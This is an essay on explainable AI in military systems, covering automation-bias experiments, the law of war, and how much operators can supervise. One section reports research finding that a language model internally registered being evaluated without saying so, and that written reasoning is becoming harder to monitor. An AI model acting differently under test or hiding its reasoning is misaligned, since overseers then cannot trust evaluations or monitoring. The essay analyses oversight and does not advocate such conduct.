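- Task performance is how well the person and the machine do the job together, for example how many vehicles they identify correctly.

Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test explainability with people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

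People can accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias) or reject it despite evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The automated identification system failed, and the organisation habitually defaulted to the automated settings. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

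### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a detector labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. An operator accepts or rejects each label, and a decision is right if the operator accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one. The invented numbers below compare three versions of the software.

| Version | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
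|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 70 | 8 | 82 |
| Persuasive explanations | 78 | 18 | 80 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 76 | 4 | 92 |

With persuasive explanations, the operator accepts 96 labels instead of 78 and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But the operator makes fewer right decisions and accepts more than twice as many wrong labels, any of which could be a bus labeled as a tank. With explanations that expose errors, the operator accepts 80 labels and makes 10 more right decisions than without explanations. If a study measured only trust, the persuasive explanations would therefore look better, even though they lead to worse decisions.

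### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The most recent experiment with military participants is Kahn and colleagues' May 2025 test of 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The software chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

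The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, which used the same task.

In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. The denominators appear to include trials with correct advice, so the rates for wrong advice alone should be about twice as high. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

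Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that military education helps, but they do not claim to have shown the cause. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The cadets also took the test three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had made many people familiar with AI mistakes. Adjusting for practice scores deals with some of this, but not with the three-year gap.

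The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the measure counts everyone who did not change their answer after correct advice. That appears to include many trials in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, so there was no reason to change anything. The paper describes the analysis as limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions).

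Participants received no explanation of the advice, only a line stating that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read the first description and 4.6% when they read the second. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim unrelated to its quality.

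In their original survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by it. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

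These percentages measure willingness to switch rather than automation bias itself, because half the advice was right and some of the switches were therefore improvements. There is also little data at the upper end of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some operators overconfident, but it did not test any training course.

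### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook's experiments found far more reliance on bad advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Each of 12 trials went as follows:

1. Eight aerial pictures of buildings flashed by for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian".
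2. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, at random.
4. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

The researchers showed participants images of children and of drone strike damage so that they would take the task seriously. The robot told them that it could make mistakes. Even so, when it disagreed, the students reversed 58.3% of their identifications and the online participants 67.3%. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Participants reversed 65.1% of their answers when a machine disagreed through a text box, almost as many as the 67.9% they reversed when a talking humanoid disagreed.

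Participants who changed their answers acted reasonably given what they believed. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time, believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, either the robot is right and the person wrong (0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28) or the reverse (0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13). The robot should then be right in 0.28 / 0.41, or 68%, of disagreements, so the person should switch. But the real robot was right only half the time. At that accuracy, it would be right in only 35% of disagreements, and switching would make the person less accurate.

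The error was in the estimate of the robot's ability. Online participants rated the robot's skill at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They had no results to base either rating on, because the researchers never revealed the right answers. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews experiments in which participants typically learned the right answer after each decision. Those participants were more willing to trust accurate machines than inaccurate ones. Military operators may be in either position. Someone who identifies vehicles on a training range can find out within minutes whether they were right, while an analyst who recommends a strike on a building may never learn who was inside.

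Holbrook and colleagues did not test explanations. A faithful explanation would have revealed that the robot had not processed the pictures at all, and participants could then have ignored the robot. The robot might have persuaded even more of them with a plausible but invented explanation, such as "I recognised the symbol over the roof".

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people are also open to influence when there is no right answer. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months in command exercises with a robot or a human assistant. They then chose, on a five-step scale, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) as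 for the human (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

Nobody answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about it again. The changes also can't be called overreliance, because the question had no correct answer. The result does show how much the order of advice can matter. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems present competing values together instead of one at a time.

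### Explanations during a mission

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied people supervising several search drones. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five simulated missions lasting about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The screen showed a map, live video and explanations such as "flying lower and slower because of mist". Some explanations were false because the drone had misread its surroundings.

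Two of the videos showed similar events: one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that was not there. With minimal explanations, 64% of the online workers were aware of both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% when the explanations were detailed and included video frames and changes in speed and altitude. This fits participants' complaints that too much was happening at once. But the 78 workers were spread over five videos, about 16 per video on average, so two or three people could account for the difference. Reported workload was about the same with minimal explanations (86 out of 100) and detailed ones (84.5).

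In another video, a drone mistook an object for a person and started to follow it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted its account. Online workers who watched this video answered 23% of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a single drone was right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. They may be right, but every video had explanations, so the study cannot show how many people would have noticed the mistakes without them.

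To reduce the overload, their software displays a detailed explanation only if the drone's confidence is below a threshold. This saves the operator's attention when the drone is confident and correct, but it also leaves the operator with less information for catching the drone's confident errors.

Older defence research was more encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), part of the US Army's research on transparency, participants directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent proposed two plans and recommended one. Participants used three versions of the display, which showed progressively more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong. Performance and trust rose with transparency,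 but workload and response times did not.

The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group with a similar result. People allocated resources with help from an AI planner, and those who received explanations performed better and trusted the planner more than those who did not. This is the right comparison, but the account omits the number of participants, effect sizes and separate results for good and bad plans, so readers cannot tell whether the added trust was appropriate.

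### Explanations after a mission

Explanations that come after a decision can help only if people learn something they can use next time. In the DARPA-funded project that Stefik and colleagues describe, autonomous drones delivered supplies to soldiers in simulated mountains, and users had to judge which of two drones was better for a mission. The software explained what each drone had done, why one was more capable, and where on the map the risks were. The researchers hoped users would learn to choose the better drone by themselves. The effect was small, and they concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision, to support a choice that the user and the AI make together.

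In an Army-supported experiment, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate review, described in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. They recruited 66 people at two universities in Michigan. Each participant supervised two simulated ground robots while counting objects in photographs, taking over when a robot got stuck and correcting it when it flagged the wrong vehicle. After the first mission, participants reviewed it in one of three ways: a replay with coloured overlays showing each robot's state, the hazards and the participant's own steering; a plain screen recording; or a spoken description. They then did a second mission.

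| Type of review | Average gain in performance | Average gain in situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with overlays | 24% | 19% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 9.7% |
| Spoken description | 20% | 20% |

None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nonetheless reports that the overlays improved awareness more, a claim based on the 28 participants who started with below-average awareness. Their average gain was 72% with overlays, 22% with the recording and 42% with the spoken description, but these differences were not significant either (p = 0.10). Struggling operators may plausibly benefit most, but this should be tested in a larger group.

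All three groups improved, but every group had a review, so practice alone may explain the gains. The overlays could also have explained more. A green outline showed participants that a robot was driving itself, but no overlay showed why the robot had flagged the wrong vehicle.

Language models could answer that kind of question in a review, provided the robot had logged the reason. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tool, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. A person and an AI agent build a house together in the video game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay both points of view side by side and ask GPT-4 why the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough. GPT-4 answers from a log of events and a description of the agent, not from the video. For one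 type of agent, the description includes the branch of the decision tree that was active at the time.

Gu and colleagues describe a planned experiment but report no results. Participants would build three houses, with or without the tool, while the researchers added random faults to the agent's perception, decisions or actions to see whether participants could find the cause. This is a better test than asking whether participants liked the answers, because earlier studies of language models that explained robots' logs found that the explanations were clear but not always accurate.

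### Why the results differ

Timing accounts for part of the disagreement. An explanation given before a decision has to help with only that case, whereas a lesson from a review has to carry over to a different mission. But early advice can stop people from thinking for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request, since such measures reduced overreliance in a study about planning healthy meals. Deliberating first may not be enough, though, because most participants in their own experiments gave way to the robot even after committing to an answer.

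Workload also matters, though the number of robots may matter less than the number of things an operator must attend to at once. Mercado's participants handled several vehicles but considered plans for only one mission at a time. Participants in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study had to check two drones' reports against two video streams within seconds, and longer explanations gave them more to read. Only about 20% of the online workers reported looking at both streams.

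Expertise helps when it gives people an independent way to check the machine. The cadets knew how to recognise the aircraft and resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. Six of the seven people with drone experience followed both events in the video with minimal explanations, a larger share than among the online workers. Yet most of them accepted the false detection of a person, because spotting that error required looking closely at the picture, and knowing how to fly a drone was of little help.

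The most important difference is probably whether an explanation contains something an operator can recognise as wrong. Mercado's participants could compare the agent's reasons with what they knew about the commander's intent. In Schneider and colleagues' study of mission plans, the explanation listed the ambulance's speed, so a user could spot the wrong number. Some of the police officers who tried Zhou and colleagues' video tool dismissed false alarms by looking at the image. An operator who reads "Person detected, now tracking" cannot tell whether it is wrong without also checking the video. This would also explain why DARPA's researchers found explanations more useful when the AI was wrong, since an explanation adds little when the AI is right and the user would have accepted its answer anyway.

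### Students, simulations and soldiers under fire

On the same aircraft task, young civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often as cadets, so experiments with students and online workers may exaggerate how often trained soldiers would follow such advice. But the cadets were not experienced soldiers. Their average age was under 23, and they took part for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

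Simulations may err in the other direction. In the aircraft and drone-strike experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, but a system that an army would deploy should be right far more often. Accepting its advice would be safer on average, but operators would find it harder to stay vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may barely look at the next one, and an experiment with ten or twelve trials cannot reproduce this.

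A ten-second limit also cannot reproduce fear, exhaustion or responsibility for a death, and it is unclear how these would affect operators' decisions. Stress could make operators defer to the machine because they have no time to check it, or cling to their first impression, as the Vincennes crew apparently did. If a unit's procedures require operators to accept the software's recommendations, their individual judgment has little effect. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and they call for tests with people who have relevant expertise.

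Comparisons within an experiment probably apply to real operations better than its percentages do. There is no reason to expect real drone operators to reverse 58% or 67% of their decisions when a robot disagrees. But people under fire are unlikely to be able to read two detailed explanations at once if people in a quiet room cannot.

Neither study of cadets compared advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. A direct test would make that comparison with trained operators over long shifts, using a system that is usually right, and would separately count the correct and wrong recommendations they accept.

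## Whether lawful use requires an explainable system

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as relevant to the responsible use of AI in weapons, as Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes. A stronger claim is that the law of war already rules out AI that nobody can explain. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

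1. An attacker must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects.
2. Nobody can do so with a black box.
3. Explanations supply the missing understanding.
4. Therefore, military AI must be explainable.

The law requires foresight, but this does not prove that every system must be explainable. People can sometimes predict what a system will do without being able to explain it, and explanations can be false.

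### How much an attacker must foresee

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The proportionality rule requires an attacker to estimate the civilian harm in advance.

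None of this requires certainty. An artillery officer cannot know where the next shell will land, but may know from test firings that about half land more than 100 metres from the aim point. That is enough to see the danger in firing at a target 60 metres from a school, even without knowing why any particular shell missed.

Article 51(4) does not mention explanations either. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether an AI process can be discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. For the proportionality rule, Boothby then rephrases the question to be about an attack process whose outcome nobody can predict. But the two questions can have different answers, and the proportionality rule concerns what an attacker expects to happen.

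It is unclear how much foresight lawful use requires. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes uncertainty about what role predictability and understandability play in complying with existing law, and about how to measure suitable thresholds for them. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, also notes a lack of clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand the systems they use.

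### Wood's comparison with combat dogs

Wood's case against requiring explanations starts with autonomous weapons that contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the kind of signals that radar stations and jammers emit. A ship's close-in defence gun identifies threats mainly by their speed and heading. Soldiers who have trained with such weapons know when they work and when they don't, and don't need built-in explanations.

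These examples show that a weapon can be lawful without XAI, but the weapons are not black boxes, so the examples do not show that people can predict one. Anyone who knows the missile's rule can work out, without a test, that it might fly towards an airport radar with a similar signal. People who know how a weapon works can predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested, but they usually do not know how a neural network works in this sense.

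*Explainable AI in the military domain* gives a better example, the combat assault dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, yet armies have long used animals in war. The dog trains extensively with a handler, who learns when it will behave normally, when it may not, and when it is sure to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do, but the handler can probably better predict what this dog will do.

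Wood also describes a pet dog, Buddy, who has at least six distinct ways of sniffing. When Buddy knows food is nearby, the sniffing gets faster and more frantic. This explanation is true but of little use to a stranger, who doesn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

Wood concludes that an opaque military system needs a dedicated handler who trains with it from an early stage and is responsible for that system or a small group of linked ones. A well-trained human-machine team matters more than explanations. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition under which the weapon might encounter a target, so it would either be too long to use or omit something important.

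A supervisor who can stop the weapon could in principle use an explanation, but a short one may omit the subtle factor behind a mistake, and a long one may require more time and technical training than a soldier has. The experiments on operators gave mixed results, which is consistent with these limits.

Wood also fears that explanations could make armies careless. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or that training on one system qualifies people for another, and explainability could become a formality. Wood's historical example is the USS Vincennes' attack on an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people. In an account Wood quotes, the causes were overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface. Kahn and colleagues instead treat the attack as a case of too little trust in the system, but in neither account was unexplainable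 software the cause.

Wood still considers XAI useful to engineers, who can use explanations to train a system faster, check that it responds to the right information and find the fault when it does something unwanted. Wood's doubts are about the value of explanations to soldiers in combat.

The analogy is helpful but has limits. A frightened dog usually shows its fear, while a classifier can return "tank, 97%" for an object unlike anything in its training data. A handler may work with one dog for years, but a software update can change every drone in a unit overnight. If a thousand drones run the same network, they all share its flaws, but a handler who knows one drone also knows its identical copies, at least until the next update.

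Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and that designers set their systems to miss some real targets in order to avoid false ones. For simplicity, Wood leaves out systems that keep learning during a mission. A state that is losing a war may not meet these conditions.

### Fog, false signals and past tests

Handlers and testers both base their predictions on past behaviour. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 vehicles in a test without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, even if they don't know how the detector works. But the figure applies only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test.

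Holland Michel's UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is understandable if people can follow the reasons for its actions. In a passage that Wood quotes, Holland Michel imagines an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be exceptionally reliable, but the people who send it in don't know what it will encounter, so they can't know exactly what it will do. Holland Michel considers some degree of this "operational unpredictability" inherent in all autonomous systems.

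Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. People only need to be able to predict what the drone will do if it meets a given situation. If it always turns back when a passage is less than a metre wide, they can rely on that without knowing how wide the passages are. This answers the objection for situations that testers have thought of, but not if the drone flies into smoke and nobody knows how its network responds to smoke.

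Unfamiliar conditions are common in war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cautions that they may cause AI weapons to misclassify targets. In an example from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a robot's camera, trained in desert glare, misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data can also lead to unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law.

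An average error rate can hide such a weakness. If a detector mislabels 2% of vehicles in clear weather and 30% in fog, and a tenth of the test images show fog, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%, but during a foggy week it would be 30%. A handler who had flown the drone in fog would know to keep it on the ground, even without an explanation of why fog causes the errors, and Wood wants handlers to have this kind of knowledge.

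Deception is harder to deal with, because an enemy looks for situations that the handler has never seen. Schraagen notes in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that small changes to an image can easily fool a neural network that classifies it. Popular Science describes a scout robot that receives false location data from an enemy and marks the wrong street as safe. People can deceive dogs too, but they can't practise on an identical copy of the dog, as they could with a captured robot.

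The claim that nobody can foresee or limit the effects of a black box is therefore too strong, though it is much more plausible for a system that operates among civilians against an enemy who has had time to study it. In other settings, the surroundings limit the harm. Wood gives the example of a DARPA programme that trained AI pilots for dogfights. The pilots' decisions are almost certainly opaque in part, but targeting mistakes are much less likely in a fight between jets.

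### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even where people can't predict what a black box will do, an explanation makes up for this only if it is faithful. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps explain how a network classified a picture of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet the maps are very similar. A person who saw only the husky map might find it convincing without realising that nearly the same map could support an absurd answer.

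Language models can give fluent explanations that misstate how they reached an answer. Suppose a model recommends the northern of two convoy routes and states that this route has fewer bridges. That may be true, but the model might have recommended the route because it came first in the request. An officer could check the number of bridges and still not know what determined the recommendation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a gap of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. In some tests, the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, but it did not mention this in its output. Their method works as follows:

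1. One language model turns a list of numbers from inside Claude into a written description.
2. A second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
3. Training rewards both models for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

If the second model can reconstruct the numbers well, the description must contain information about them. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even for making sense to people, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

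Relying on test results instead of explanations is risky if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one, because a good result may not carry over to a real mission. This is more of a concern for language models that advise a headquarters than for a simple image classifier on a drone.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

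Researchers can also study the network itself. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts people can understand. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has worked better. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

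Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, even in very large models. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, pointing to neurons such as one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. After the network's design was improved, with its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% were.

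Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, image classifiers on drones may be much easier to explain than most people assume. Armies would still need to use knowledge of individual neurons to predict, for example, how a network will label a tank under a camouflage net.

If Lindsey is right, no large neural network could currently satisfy a legal requirement for a complete and faithful explanation. If the law accepted a partial explanation, lawyers would have to specify what it must include, and a plausible sentence from a language model should not qualify.

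### A choice between two detectors

Suppose an army can buy one of two detectors for vehicles on a road. Detector A mislabels 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as military and gives no explanation. Detector B mislabels 50 but gives a faithful explanation every time.

If the errors are random, the army should probably choose A. B's operators would have to catch 30 of its 50 mistakes to match A. The law requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm, so it would be odd if it also required the detector that put more civilians in danger.

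Now suppose an enemy wants the army to discredit itself by attacking civilians. The enemy uses captured copies of the detectors to discover that a striped tarpaulin on the roof makes either one return "tank", and gets such tarpaulins onto 200 of the 1,000 vehicles. Detector A now makes 216 mistakes, 200 because of the tarpaulins and 16 among the other 800 vehicles. Its original error rate of 2% was measured on vehicles that nobody had altered to deceive it.

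Detector B would mislead its operators 240 times if they didn't read its explanations, which would show that the label came from the stripes. If the operators noticed this after 20 striped vehicles and checked the remaining 180 themselves without error, B would mislead them only 60 times.

| Situation | Wrong labels accepted with A | Wrong labels accepted with B |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, none caught | 20 | 50 |
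| Tarpaulins, trick not noticed | 216 | 240 |
| Tarpaulins, B's explanations reveal the trick after 20 vehicles | 216 | 60 |

A's operators might also discover the trick, since the stripes are visible in the pictures. But they would first have to realise that the labels were wrong and then guess the cause, and faithful explanations can shorten that search.

B has an advantage only if the trick produces a strange reason. Even a faithful explanation would give no warning of a realistic decoy, such as a plywood truck. Explanations would also come too late if the detector controlled a weapon that attacked without supervision, because nobody would read them until after the first strikes.

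The army may not have to make this choice. It could buy A, hire people to try to fool it before deployment, and use tools such as D-RISE to map which parts of the image influence its labels. These maps might be less faithful than B's explanations, but they could help the testers find the stripes.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The protocol does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policies.

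The reviewer considers the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, and Boothby notes that a change in those circumstances requires new legal advice. Boothby argues that tests of AI must reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data the system will receive and the tasks it will perform. Testers must also check that the system reliably warns the operator when it isn't working as designed because of hacking, corrupted software, bias or deception by the AI. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the possible causes of such failures, which is probably impossible for a large neural network because it can have weaknesses that nobody has discovered.

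Good test results may not be enough, because a system can reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Explanations can help uncover this before deployment. Suppose a detector finds 970 of 1,000 tanks in a test, but saliency maps suggest it is responding to track marks in the mud. Testers can then try it on 100 tanks parked on tarmac. If it finds only 55, the reviewer can restrict its use or send it back to the developers.

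The saliency maps do not have to be perfectly faithful for this purpose. If they are wrong about the mud, the detector will do well on tarmac and the testers will have lost only an afternoon. During a mission, nobody has time for such a test, and the same mistake could lead an operator to reject a correct warning. This is a good reason to agree with Wood that explanations are most useful during development. Schraagen likewise wants explainability so that developers and certification authorities can scrutinise a system.

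Reviews of robot teams need more than an explanation from each robot. Boothby asks whether linking several AI systems could make their combined output impossible to explain, even if each system's output is explainable alone. The three drones that all skipped the same bridge had this problem. A reviewer would therefore need tests of the whole team, including some with delayed messages and missing members.

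Boothby thinks states will treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set minimum levels for different uses, perhaps on a scale from zero to ten. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten. But a score of seven is of little use unless someone defines what it measures. A reviewer could more easily check an error rate for a named task in stated conditions.

Boothby acknowledges that human decision-makers also make mistakes, but argues that people can understand a human's errors and learn from them, which may not be possible with AI. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because humans are opaque too, as Wood points out, and an officer can sincerely give the wrong reason for a decision. Engineers can also show a detector the same image again with one feature removed, but nobody can cleanly repeat that experiment on an officer who remembers the first image.

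Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision, wants the law to require "explicability" in autonomous weapons. It argues that this would prohibit some kinds of system and give national reviewers a basis for scrutinising others. States could add such a rule through treaty talks. Existing law already lets a reviewer reject a detector for use in a city because too little is known about its errors, and approve the same detector for finding warships in an area without civilian shipping.

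The restrictions then have to reach the people who use the weapon. Boothby writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues are lawful within the limits in the state's documents. If the weapon performed badly in tests on tarmac, those documents need to include that result.

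## Human oversight of autonomous military robots

Restrictions from a legal review protect civilians only if someone can apply them during a mission. An operator who knows that a detector performs badly on tarmac still needs a usable picture, enough time to look at it and a way to stop the attack. A person can lack all three and still be "in the loop", the condition that debates about oversight often focus on.

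### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a weapon finds a possible target, a person or program decides whether to attack it, and the weapon fires or moves on. An operator in the loop must approve each attack, while an operator on the loop can only stop it. The difference matters mainly when the operator does nothing, because the weapon then holds its fire if the operator is in the loop but attacks if the operator is on it.

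Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" does not show how good their decisions are. Suppose a drone sends its operator a blurred picture labelled "tank, 84%" with a five-second countdown, and the operator presses "approve". The operator is in the loop but cannot tell whether anyone lives in the house next to the vehicle. An officer who supervises a ship's defence gun is only on the loop, but has more control than the drone operator if they chose the sector the gun covers, can see on radar that no airliner is near it, and have time to switch the gun off.

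In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, dismisses the human in the loop as "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. In his view, everyone is happy when an operator correctly agrees with the AI, but an operator who correctly disagrees changes nothing.

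The pressure may be even greater than this example suggests. An operator who wrongly stops an attack may have to explain why an enemy tank got away, but when an operator rightly stops an attack on a bus, often nobody learns that the bus was in danger. Human approval can still be useful. In the West Point experiment, cadets usually rejected wrong advice when they could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

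Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, asks in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) what supervision would keep operators from being a "rubber stamp" for the machine's recommendations. The question also applies to software that proposes targets for people to approve, which the international talks on autonomous weapons largely do not cover. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy considers the talks too narrow for this reason and points out that US forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, a single team working around the clock would have had 86 seconds to review each target. Many teams presumably shared the work, so the actual time per target could be much longer, but the daily total is not enough to determine whether reviewers had time to reject a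 target.

### Ten drones and one operator

Suppose one operator has to approve attacks by ten drones. Each drone sends a request every two minutes, and the operator needs 20 seconds to study the picture and decide. Ten requests take 200 seconds to review, but ten new ones arrive every 120 seconds, so the operator can answer only six out of every ten.

If drones send an operator 300 requests an hour for approval to attack, and the operator needs 20 seconds to decide each one properly, the operator will have answered 180 after an hour and 120 will be waiting. A new request would then get an answer in about 40 minutes. The operator could keep up by spending 12 seconds on each request. A human would still approve every attack, but with only 60% of the time needed for a proper decision.

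If the operator is in the loop and takes the full 20 seconds, the drones miss four possible targets every two minutes. If the army instead puts the same operator on the loop, with the same screen and workload, and lets the drones attack unless told otherwise, four attacks go ahead unreviewed in the same time, or 120 an hour.

Each request could also include an explanation, such as a saliency map and a sentence about why the drone classified the vehicle as hostile. If the explanation takes 10 seconds to read and saves no time elsewhere, each decision takes 30 seconds instead of 20. The ten drones then create 300 seconds of work every two minutes, and the operator can answer only four of the ten requests in that time.

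Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that requests arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, several may come at once, and the operator can't make up for it by working during quiet moments before they arrive. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator looks at a request:

wait = u × t / (2 × (1 − u))

Here t is the time per decision and u is the share of the operator's time spent on the requests. With five drones and no explanations, u is 100/120, or 0.83, and the average wait is 50 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 700 metres in that time.

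| Drones | Work per 120 seconds | Average wait | Work with explanations | Average wait with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 s | 10 s | 90 s | 45 s |
| 4 | 80 s | 20 s | 120 s | Keeps growing |
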